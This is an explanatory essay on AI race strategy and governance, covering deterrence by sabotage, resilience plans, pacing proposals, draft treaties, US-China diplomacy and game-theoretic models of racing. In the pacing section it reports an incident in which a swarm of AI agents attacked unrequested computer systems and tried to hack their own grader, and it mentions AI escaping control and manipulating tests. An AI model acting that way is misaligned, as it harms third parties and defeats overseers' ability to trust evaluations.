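Governments have gone to war before to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Rendall and colleagues, citing a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over apparently harmless activity in a nuclear-armed country. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they can imagine a government doing so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be most likely if it were evident that the rival's AI was already improving itself explosively. The attacker would then need strong enough evidence to justify a war while it still had time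 to act, and it might never have both at once.

Supporters of MAIM cite precedents whose targets were much weaker than China or the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Unlike Iran, both China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

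The leader in AI could therefore try to deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously more so than a MAIM policy without agreed red lines. It would also keep an American victory possible, which some people in Washington would be reluctant to give up.

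A country with little AI of its own might be the most willing to attack. China can hope to catch up with the United States or steal its models. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason to turn to sabotage because it cannot compete. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a state might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. An understanding between China and the United States would not remove that danger.

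Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate, if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

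Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a delay of that length, so the first two alone put the chance of such a delay at 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that China's attacks work and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome in which a world war would be most likely. These are one researcher's guesses, but they make such a confrontation not much less likely than a settlement.

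### Whether the doctrine itself adds to the danger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with growing suspicion and might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the suspicion comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without any doctrine. They argue that states could make a mistaken attack less likely by discussing red lines and agreeing on an escalation ladder. They also reject their critics' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and threatening to sabotage its project is self-defence.

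Frightened governments might attack data centres even if no one had written about MAIM, as its supporters say. But the doctrine would change what states do beforehand. They would develop better ways to attack each other's AI projects, and some would leave their own easier to attack. One step Delaney lists for supporters of MAIM is to forgo the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into a project and disable it without bombing it.

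*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for much better protection of AI models against theft by terrorists, which is hard to reconcile with leaving AI companies open to sabotage by states. A company would need defences that keep out a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. That may be possible today, because intelligence services have far more skill and money. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to narrow the gap by giving less skilled attackers abilities that only states used to have.

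Whether the extra danger is worth accepting depends largely on how hard it would be to control superintelligence. Delaney notes that someone who thinks this is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some physical attacks to get one. Someone who expects developers to succeed without a pause, or whose greatest fear is that a nuclear war could ruin humanity's long-term future, would not.

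### Preparing to ride out a rival's AGI

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes a way to reduce the fear of a rival's AGI without threatening to destroy it. It advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as they appeared, and try to keep as many options as possible for a world with advanced AI.

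Frelinger and Mueller draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. An AI industry that would recover quickly gives a rival less to gain by attacking, just as nuclear forces that can survive a first strike do. A government that expects to survive its rival's AGI also has less reason to attack first.

Under Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", China and the United States would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr reasons that superintelligence will come in "a thousand incremental steps", sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment will let one country impose its will on the rest.

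Gradual progress complicates MAIM, but it helps a government that is building up its defences. The government can act on early warnings, such as the AI companies' open letter about cyberattacks in August 2026, without deciding whether a rival has crossed a red line that justifies an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave data centres exposed, and would treat heavy fortification as a sign that a country was preparing a bid for dominance. Mazarr instead wants data centres hidden, dispersed and hardened so that nobody is tempted to attack. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice while China thought in terms of MAIM, China could see the American precautions as a reason to attack before they were complete.

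Resilience may also fail if progress is sudden. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a rival whose AI improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one. An anonymous review of the Rideout proposal, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that a country facing such a rival might only postpone its defeat, because its defences could not adapt fast enough. Protecting American data centres would also do little against a rival's superintelligence that had escaped control. Because Rideout does not try to slow anyone down, developers keep all their existing reasons to build the next system, and governments gain a reason to buy it for defence.

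## The case for agreed limits on the pace of development

A government that wants to slow down usually fears that its rival will not. An agreement would make each country's restraint depend on the other's, so neither would have to hold back alone or threaten to attack the other's data centres.

An agreement could work even if cheating were possible. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 2 to each country and racing alone is worth 3, so a cheat gains 1. If the other country would catch the cheat half the time, any penalty greater than 2 would remove the temptation. Shlomit Wagman reaches a similar conclusion in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), after years of international work against money laundering. Wagman thinks the U.S. and Chinese governments can go on disagreeing about censorship, surveillance and military uses of AI, as long as both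 see that they would lose from an AI system that escaped control or helped someone cause a biological catastrophe.

### What the extra time would buy

In January 2026 Dario Amodei saw no way to enforce a promise to stop. By September he was calling for an attempt at global coordination, though he still thought compliance would be hard to verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could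 take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend).

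He had seen little point in the pause that some researchers demanded in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way. Studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's partially working systems give developers a reason to hurry, but they also misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, which makes a slowdown more useful than it would have been three years ago.

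A slowdown helps only if developers use it for safety work, and they might prefer to spend it preparing to expand once it ends. Finke (2026) raises this problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* for any limit with a fixed end date, because companies can expect it to lapse.

### From narrow bans to a speed limit

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes, in order of difficulty, several levels of international agreement that Amodei set out. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons or helping users make them. Signatories would give up almost nothing, but they could go on racing as before.

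The next step is an agreement to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Each country would give up some time and secrecy. But a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it, so a rule about release would not slow that research.

Amodei expects a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to be harder to negotiate than less demanding agreements. The most demanding agreement would pace or pause all frontier development, including progress that comes from human researchers or more compute.

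A limit on the pace of development could take the form of a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes such a wait among its principles for American legislation. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself.

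Suppose AI became so good at research that each model could build its successor in 30 days. The number of generations in a year would then depend heavily on the wait:

| Waiting period | Time per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | About 12 |
| 14 days | 44 days | About 8 |
| 60 days | 90 days | About 4 |
| 90 days | 120 days | About 3 |

The wait would slow developers less today, because people and older models can keep working on the next system, but it would slow them more as AI took over more of the research. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

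He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Once both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike, more missiles added little, so a cap left them about as secure as before. Under a speed limit, both countries would still be moving towards systems that might upset the balance between them, and the country behind would have no equivalent of a second-strike capability. A waiting period would also leave companies free to add compute, much as SALT I left both countries free to add warheads.

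A speed limit also favours the leader. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries halved their speed, the United States would keep the same advantage in capability, and China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level. If both instead accepted a ceiling at that level, China could catch up in seven months. A leader should therefore prefer a speed limit and a follower should prefer a ceiling.

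Wagman would have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating over speed. These signs could include AI doing much more research on its own, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in compute. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached the dangerous capability.

Neither country would give up anything until then, which makes the agreement easier to sign but perhaps harder to keep. The signs would appear just when the next system looked most valuable, and each government would have a reason to argue that they did not quite count. Deterrence by sabotage also has vague red lines, but a false alarm under Wagman's plan would cause an unnecessary pause rather than an attack.

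### Ceilings on training and data centres

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous AI research until superintelligence could be developed safely. The draft relies heavily on verification because the parties would not trust each other. People could continue to use current AI systems that are safe.

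Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. The world would also miss some benefits of more advanced AI. They accept these drawbacks because they believe that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous, so readers who think the danger is small could cite the same drawbacks to argue against the treaty.

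Limiting compute alone would not stop progress. Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would still improve models trained with the same amount of compute. This partly explains why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. Research is harder to restrict, though, because people can develop new ideas without a dedicated building or power supply.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder limit, a cap on the gigawatts of new data centres that the United States and China can each build. It assumes that recursive self-improvement will need enormous new capacity. The cap would be simple to explain, and neither country would have to close existing data centres. Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, recommends a nuclear limit for similar reasons. The United States, Russia and China would each keep to at most 700 deployed missiles and heavy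 bombers, a limit that all three already meet and that satellites can check. But Lewis's limit gives China room to grow towards the others, whereas an equal cap on new data centres would preserve any existing US advantage in compute.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about dangerous AI, published a proposal, Plan A. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). As summarised in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly regulate AI, track 98.5 per cent of chips and audit the data centres that use them. The plan allows one or two years to develop the technology for checking compliance.

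Plan A would let AI advance rapidly in the early 2030s, then pause it in the middle of the decade at about the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment. Developers would then deploy millions of these systems. Even with the delay, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The AI Futures Project also wants to stop a small group from monopolising superintelligence. Plan A would therefore let outsiders see AI research and, as *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains, let many companies and countries nearly catch up to the frontier. Openness would make it harder to hide a secret project, but it would also spread methods, so a country that later broke the agreement would start closer to the frontier. One reader objected in the online discussion of *AI 2040* that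 the plan does nothing to stop or slow dangerous research. That objection would be decisive if someone discovered how to build superintelligence with so little compute that tracking chips no longer helped.

The proposals ask for different sacrifices:

| Proposal | What it limits | Who must join | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bans (Amodei) | A few dangerous uses | Ideally every country with capable AI | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
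| Testing before release (Amodei) | Release of untested models | The United States and its adversaries | Some time and secrecy | Some time and secrecy |
| Speed limit (Amodei) | How fast AI can improve AI | All frontier developers | Its fastest route to a bigger lead | Its fastest route to catching up |
| Agreed brakes (Wagman) | Specified work, once warning signs appear | The United States and China | Nothing at first | Nothing at first |
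| Data-centre cap | New capacity | The United States and China | Future growth | The chance to close a gap in compute |
| Plan A | Runaway self-improvement | The United States and China first | Secrecy and much of its lead | The option of a secret project |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training size and dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Its lead | The chance to overtake |

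### What a cap leaves in use

A state that gives up nuclear weapons loses all their military value, but a state that accepts a cap on frontier AI keeps the value of existing systems, because companies can go on selling them and hospitals and armies can go on using them. Suppose existing AI is worth 10 units a year to a country and each year's new system would add another 2. Next year, the country would lose 12 units if it gave up AI altogether, but only 2 if it accepted a cap.

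The country would give up more each year the cap lasted, though. After five years it would be missing five systems and forgoing 10 a year, as much as its existing AI is worth. Companies would also have more reason to lobby for an exception as their margins shrank.

A company might gain more by cheating on a cap than by advancing in an open race. In an open race, it keeps its advantage only until rivals match its new model, perhaps a few months later. If everyone else obeyed a cap, only the cheat would have the better system until someone caught it. But it could hardly sell that system to the public, because customers would notice the improvement. An effective agreement would therefore remove much of the revenue from building a more capable system, but would leave the gains that a state can enjoy in secret, such as better cyber weapons and faster research.

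Governments would also want to know when the cap would rise and how they could leave the agreement. Finke examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. The paper recommends starting with a fixed period and setting up a new organisation at the beginning to decide the conditions for relaxing the limit afterwards. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would try to meet those conditions on paper whether or not AI had become safe.

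Under Finke's scheme, a country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members would have time to respond before it finished building. The right to withdraw weakens the agreement, but a government unsure how AI will develop might refuse to join without it.

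### Why the follower might refuse

A limit on AI development in both the United States and China can look fair and still leave one of them permanently behind. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a pacing deal that makes it permanently second. They want the United States to threaten "throttling", which means restricting China's access to chips and other things it needs to develop AI, unless China agrees to mutual limits.

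An example shows how such a threat could work. Suppose that for both the United States and China, coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A safe agreement that kept the United States first would give it 100 and China 20, and the United States could offer China some of its 100.

| | Without throttling | With throttling |
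|---|---|---|
| China's chance of winning a race | 30% | 10% |
| What racing is worth to China | 37.4 | 23.8 |
| What racing is worth to the United States | 64.6 | 78.2 |
| Least the United States must offer China | 17.4 | 3.8 |
| Most the United States would offer | 35.4 | 21.8 |

Without throttling, for instance, racing is worth 0.85 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) = 37.4 to China, so China would accept a safe second place, worth 20, only with at least 17.4 added. Throttling cuts that amount to 3.8. The total gain from a deal is 18 in both columns and comes entirely from avoiding the catastrophe. If both governments thought racing was safe, they would gain nothing by agreeing, whatever the United States threatened.

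The United States has already carried out part of this threat. Its rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, so American negotiators would now have to offer to relax a restriction instead of promising not to impose it. They would also have to negotiate while China still depended on foreign chips. Throttling might make Chinese leaders less willing to trust the United States to keep a deal.

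Amodei's position on chips is less flexible. In his September essay, he repeated his call to deny them to China and asked the US government to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within days. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

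The United States could instead offer China a share of the benefits of AI in return for holding back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar bargain over civilian nuclear technology. AI developers would have something to offer from the start because their unfinished systems are already useful. Plan A takes this approach furthest by letting other countries approach the frontier, so that a country in second place would not be stuck there.

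Much would depend on what the United States shared. A new medicine would be fairly safe to share, but China could not use it to build anything else. Access to an American model running in an American data centre would give China more, but the United States could end that access at any time. Chips or a copy of the model would be the most convincing offer, because the United States could not take them back, but they would also help China most if it broke the agreement.

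Opponents of pacing say China would use any American slowdown to win. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks they overestimate China's capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief, around 1960, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If China is weaker than American politicians fear, the United States can take more time over negotiations. But a weaker China would also have more reason to demand a ceiling that lets it catch up.

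### What governments have agreed

The danger of an AI catastrophe was high on the agenda when Trump and Xi prepared to meet in September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was doubtful about a deal but did not rule one out. After the summit, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help one government persuade the other that an AI system's attack was an accident, but neither measure limits what anyone can build.

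Some American think tanks wanted the dialogue to prepare for limits. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the governments define urgent safety concerns, share research and explore pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress recommended writing joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and preparing ways to check compliance. Such preparation would be useful even if neither government wanted a deal yet, because they could not quickly invent an inspection system during a crisis.

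Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account gave the AI talks one line, which called for the countries to communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but did not describe any.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Thorbecke thought the agreement set "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. Without a text, the two governments could later disagree about which actions were major or how closely a person had to be involved.

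In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a two-sentence written statement on nuclear weapons, in which they said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Lewis found only the promise of a dialogue new. If three governments with decades of experience in nuclear diplomacy could agree on so little, a detailed AI treaty is unlikely to follow quickly.

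China's domestic policy is more encouraging. In September the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI systems from development to use. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Z.AI, has said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation. Thorbecke argues that a party so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten its own. This supports Wagman's hope for a narrow agreement, but it gives the party no reason to accept second place in AI development.

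Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
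- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, but none of the four guardrails limits the pace of development or caps training. The guardrails would make such limits easier to add, because governments cannot enforce a cap on work they don't know about. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

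Burnham wants an international agreement on AI regulation before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If every government waited like this, none would have rules of its own to show that limits were workable. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the United States and China to join, since it cannot slow the leading developers by itself.

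### Whether limits would protect today's leaders

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further and says that pacing "functions like a moat", protecting the leading companies from competitors.

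How much a limit favors the leading companies depends on the rule. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would help preserve the present order among companies, as it would among countries. Rich companies could also afford expensive tests more easily. A ceiling, however, would let smaller companies catch up while the leaders waited. Amodei may be sincere and still prefer the kind of limit that suits Anthropic, so the choice of rule should not be left to him or his competitors.

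Limits agreed between states raise a similar problem. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint in principle but warns that many international versions of it would concentrate power and centralise AI development. A body able to stop dangerous projects everywhere would also have great power over the projects it allowed. Such limits could also let authoritarian governments gain ground.

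Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control unsuited to AGI and suggest alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. A small group of suppliers could agree more easily than the whole world, but it would also be well placed to serve its own interests. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that a body with broader membership, working with the United Nations, certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give countries without frontier AI a say in risks they share.

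Even an agreement with many members would need the support of the leading countries and companies. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The leaders would probably find a speed limit easiest to accept, since it would let them stay ahead. Plan A and the draft treaty would do more to satisfy the countries that are behind, but they require the United States to give up a lead that its government has repeatedly promised to protect.

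## When does it pay to race? Models and experiments

Arguments about racing often depend on numbers that nobody knows, such as the value of being first. A mathematical model can show which of these numbers would change a developer's choice, though it can't supply their values. One of the most important for AI is the intermediate payoff, the income a developer earns from unfinished systems. This income could speed up a race by rewarding whoever moves fastest, or slow it down by giving every developer something to lose.

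*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team can still benefit if a rival builds AI safely, but it benefits less the more hostile the teams are to each other. The model assumes that no team earns anything until the AI is built, so it fits a bomb programme better than an industry that sells partially working systems.

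### A race for one large prize

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) add income along the way. Two developers compete, and each can work safely or unsafely. The model has six quantities:

- *W* is the number of rounds of work a safe developer needs to finish.
- *b* is the income available in each round, which the two developers split in proportion to their speed.
- *B* is the final prize, which goes to whoever finishes first. If they tie, they share it.
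- *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer, compared with 1 for a safe one.
- *c* is what safety work costs per round.
- *p* is the probability that a developer that always works unsafely has a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers. Each tends to copy others that are doing better and occasionally tries something else, rather than calculating its best strategy. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditional, starting safe and then copying what their rival did in the previous round.

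Suppose the race takes a safe developer 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000, so winning alone is worth 100 a round. Han and colleagues set *b* at 4 and *c* at 1, which are small enough to ignore here. An unsafe developer with a speed of 1.5 finishes in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 a round, but a 60 per cent risk of disaster cuts its expected value to 60. Each developer's average payoff per round is then as follows:

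| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 60 | 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer gets a higher payoff by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe, but two unsafe developers get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had been safe.

The same comparison works for any speed *s* and risk *p*. Two safe developers each get half the prize, while two unsafe ones each get (1 − *p*) × *s*/2 of it per round. Safety is therefore better for both when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

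Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer gets ½ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − *p*) × *s* against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Safety spreads only if its two payoffs add up to more than those of unsafe behaviour. That requires ½ to be greater than (1 − *p*) × 3*s*/2, which means that *p* must be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

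With a speed of 1.5, these boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk lies between them, developers would do better if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Han and colleagues think regulation is useful in this range. Above 0.78, developers choose safety without being told to, and below 0.33, they earn more on average if everyone takes the risk.

When *p* is above 1 − 1/(2*s*), or about 0.67, a developer facing a safe rival does better by staying safe, so the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Unsafe work still spreads for values of *p* up to 0.78, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing.

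Adding competitors widens the range. With five developers, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower boundary stays at 0.33. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. This agrees with the result on the number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

The lower boundary is a poor guide for governments, because Han and colleagues count only the developers' own payoffs. The boundaries stay the same in an extension where one developer's disaster also destroys its rival's earnings, because a safe developer that has lost the race to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to lose. A society that also counted the harm to everyone else would want safety at risks far below 33 per cent.

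### What changes when the race is long

The final prize matters less as the race gets longer. With a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 a round, the prize is worth less per round than the income once the race lasts more than 2,500 rounds. In a very long race we can ignore the prize. Before allowing for disasters, the payoffs per round are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
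| Safe developer | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 2.4 | 2 |

A slower developer now gets something and has time to respond. A conditional developer loses out in the first round, then matches its unsafe rival for the rest of the race. That one loss hardly matters over thousands of rounds, while the unsafe rival still runs the risk of disaster.

With these numbers, *p* must be above 0.5 for developers to earn more if everyone is safe. But conditional developers can displace unsafe ones once *p* is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, safety can therefore spread even though developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, the opposite of their advice for a short one.

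That conclusion partly depends on a questionable detail in their payoff table, which applies the risk of disaster to developers that are always unsafe but not to a conditional developer that has switched to unsafe work. If both ran the same risk, conditional developers would spread only when *p* was above 0.5, and the gap would close.

Monitoring can open the gap again. If customers discover unsafe work half the time and refuse to buy that round's product, developers that are always safe have the advantage at any level of risk. Yet when *p* is below 0.33, developers would still earn more on average if they were all unsafe. This comparison of earnings again leaves out the public, which might want developers to give up some income for safety.

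Income earned during the race makes restraint easier in this model, because the slower developer gets a share and can punish a rival that cuts corners. But a developer that earns more in one round is no faster in the next, whereas a real AI company can spend its revenue on compute.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

Developers in Han's model know how much work remains, but in reality nobody knows how far away AGI is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, treats its arrival as random. The paper begins with a single decision in which two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, and exactly one of them builds AGI.

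Let *V*₁ be the value of building AGI first and *V*₂ the value of coming second. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country causes both to lose *K*, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or a war.

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It will therefore accelerate if

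(0.5 − *x*) × (*V*₁ − *V*₂) > *K*.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the harm from a catastrophe, *K*, is 10, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. If *K* is 20, they are in a stag hunt, so both may hold back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however large *K* is, because it will suffer that harm either way.

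Abraham and colleagues then let the countries play repeatedly. AGI arrives in each round with probability *h*, which ends the game. Until it does, the countries collect intermediate payoffs. Call these *g* for each country if both keep to the baseline, *f* for a country that accelerates alone, and *d* for each if both accelerate. If the countries choose a pace at the start and never change it, mutual restraint is stable when

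*h*/(1 − *h*) × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*V*₁ − *V*₂) − *K*] < *g* − *f*.

The left side is small when AGI is unlikely in any one round, so the intermediate payoffs largely decide the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the catastrophe is a loss of 10. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 6/19, or about 0.32. Restraint is stable as long as a steady country earns at least that much more per round than one that accelerates alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the steady country has to earn at least 6 more.

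But intermediate payoffs can also reward speed, which makes the race harder to stop. Suppose a steady country earns 5 a round and one that accelerates alone earns 7. With a 5 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint is then stable only if the loss from catastrophe exceeds 54, compared with 16 in the single decision.

### What the threat of retaliation adds

If countries can watch each other, they can also keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger" strategy. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, the strategy's success depends mostly on whether *g* is greater than *d*, meaning that the countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both race. A country might earn more for a while by cheating, but it would then lose the higher income from both holding back.

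Suppose *g* is 5, *f* is 7 and *d* is 4, and the catastrophe is a loss of 10 as before. A country that cheats gains 2 in the first round without AGI, but loses 1 in every later one. With a 5 per cent chance of AGI each round, the countries can expect a long series of such rounds, so restraint is easily worth more. With these numbers, the threat works until the chance of AGI in each round reaches about 59 per cent. Above that, the punishment will probably come too late.

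Abraham and colleagues hold the chance of AGI constant but note that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, the threat of a race could stop deterring cheating well before the chance reaches 59 per cent. Suppose the chance doubles with each generation of AI, from 5 per cent to 10, 20, 40 and then 80. At 80 per cent, both countries will accelerate. Both can predict this at 40 per cent, so the threatened punishment for cheating is a race that is about to start anyway. Each therefore does better by cheating at 40 per cent too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation. Countries that do not know when the race would start may be able to cooperate for longer, since neither can be sure that it will start in the next generation.

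The threat also works only if a country can see its rival accelerate. In this model, governments have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, but real governments might disagree about the size of the catastrophe.

### How the size of a disaster can drop out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if a country believes its rival is about to deploy AGI, the scale of a possible catastrophe has no effect on the country's own decision about whether to deploy. The argument is easiest to follow by comparison with a nuclear first strike.

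Let *V* be what a country gains from a successful first strike, *I* the cost of launching it, *q* the chance that it succeeds, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails. Attacking is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*. Waiting is worth 0, because deterrence keeps the peace. The country should attack only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*.

If the cost is 1 and the chance of success is one half, a *D* of 10 gives a threshold of (1 + 5)/0.5 = 12. A *D* of 100 raises it to 102. The more destructive nuclear war would be, the more a country would need to gain before it attacked.

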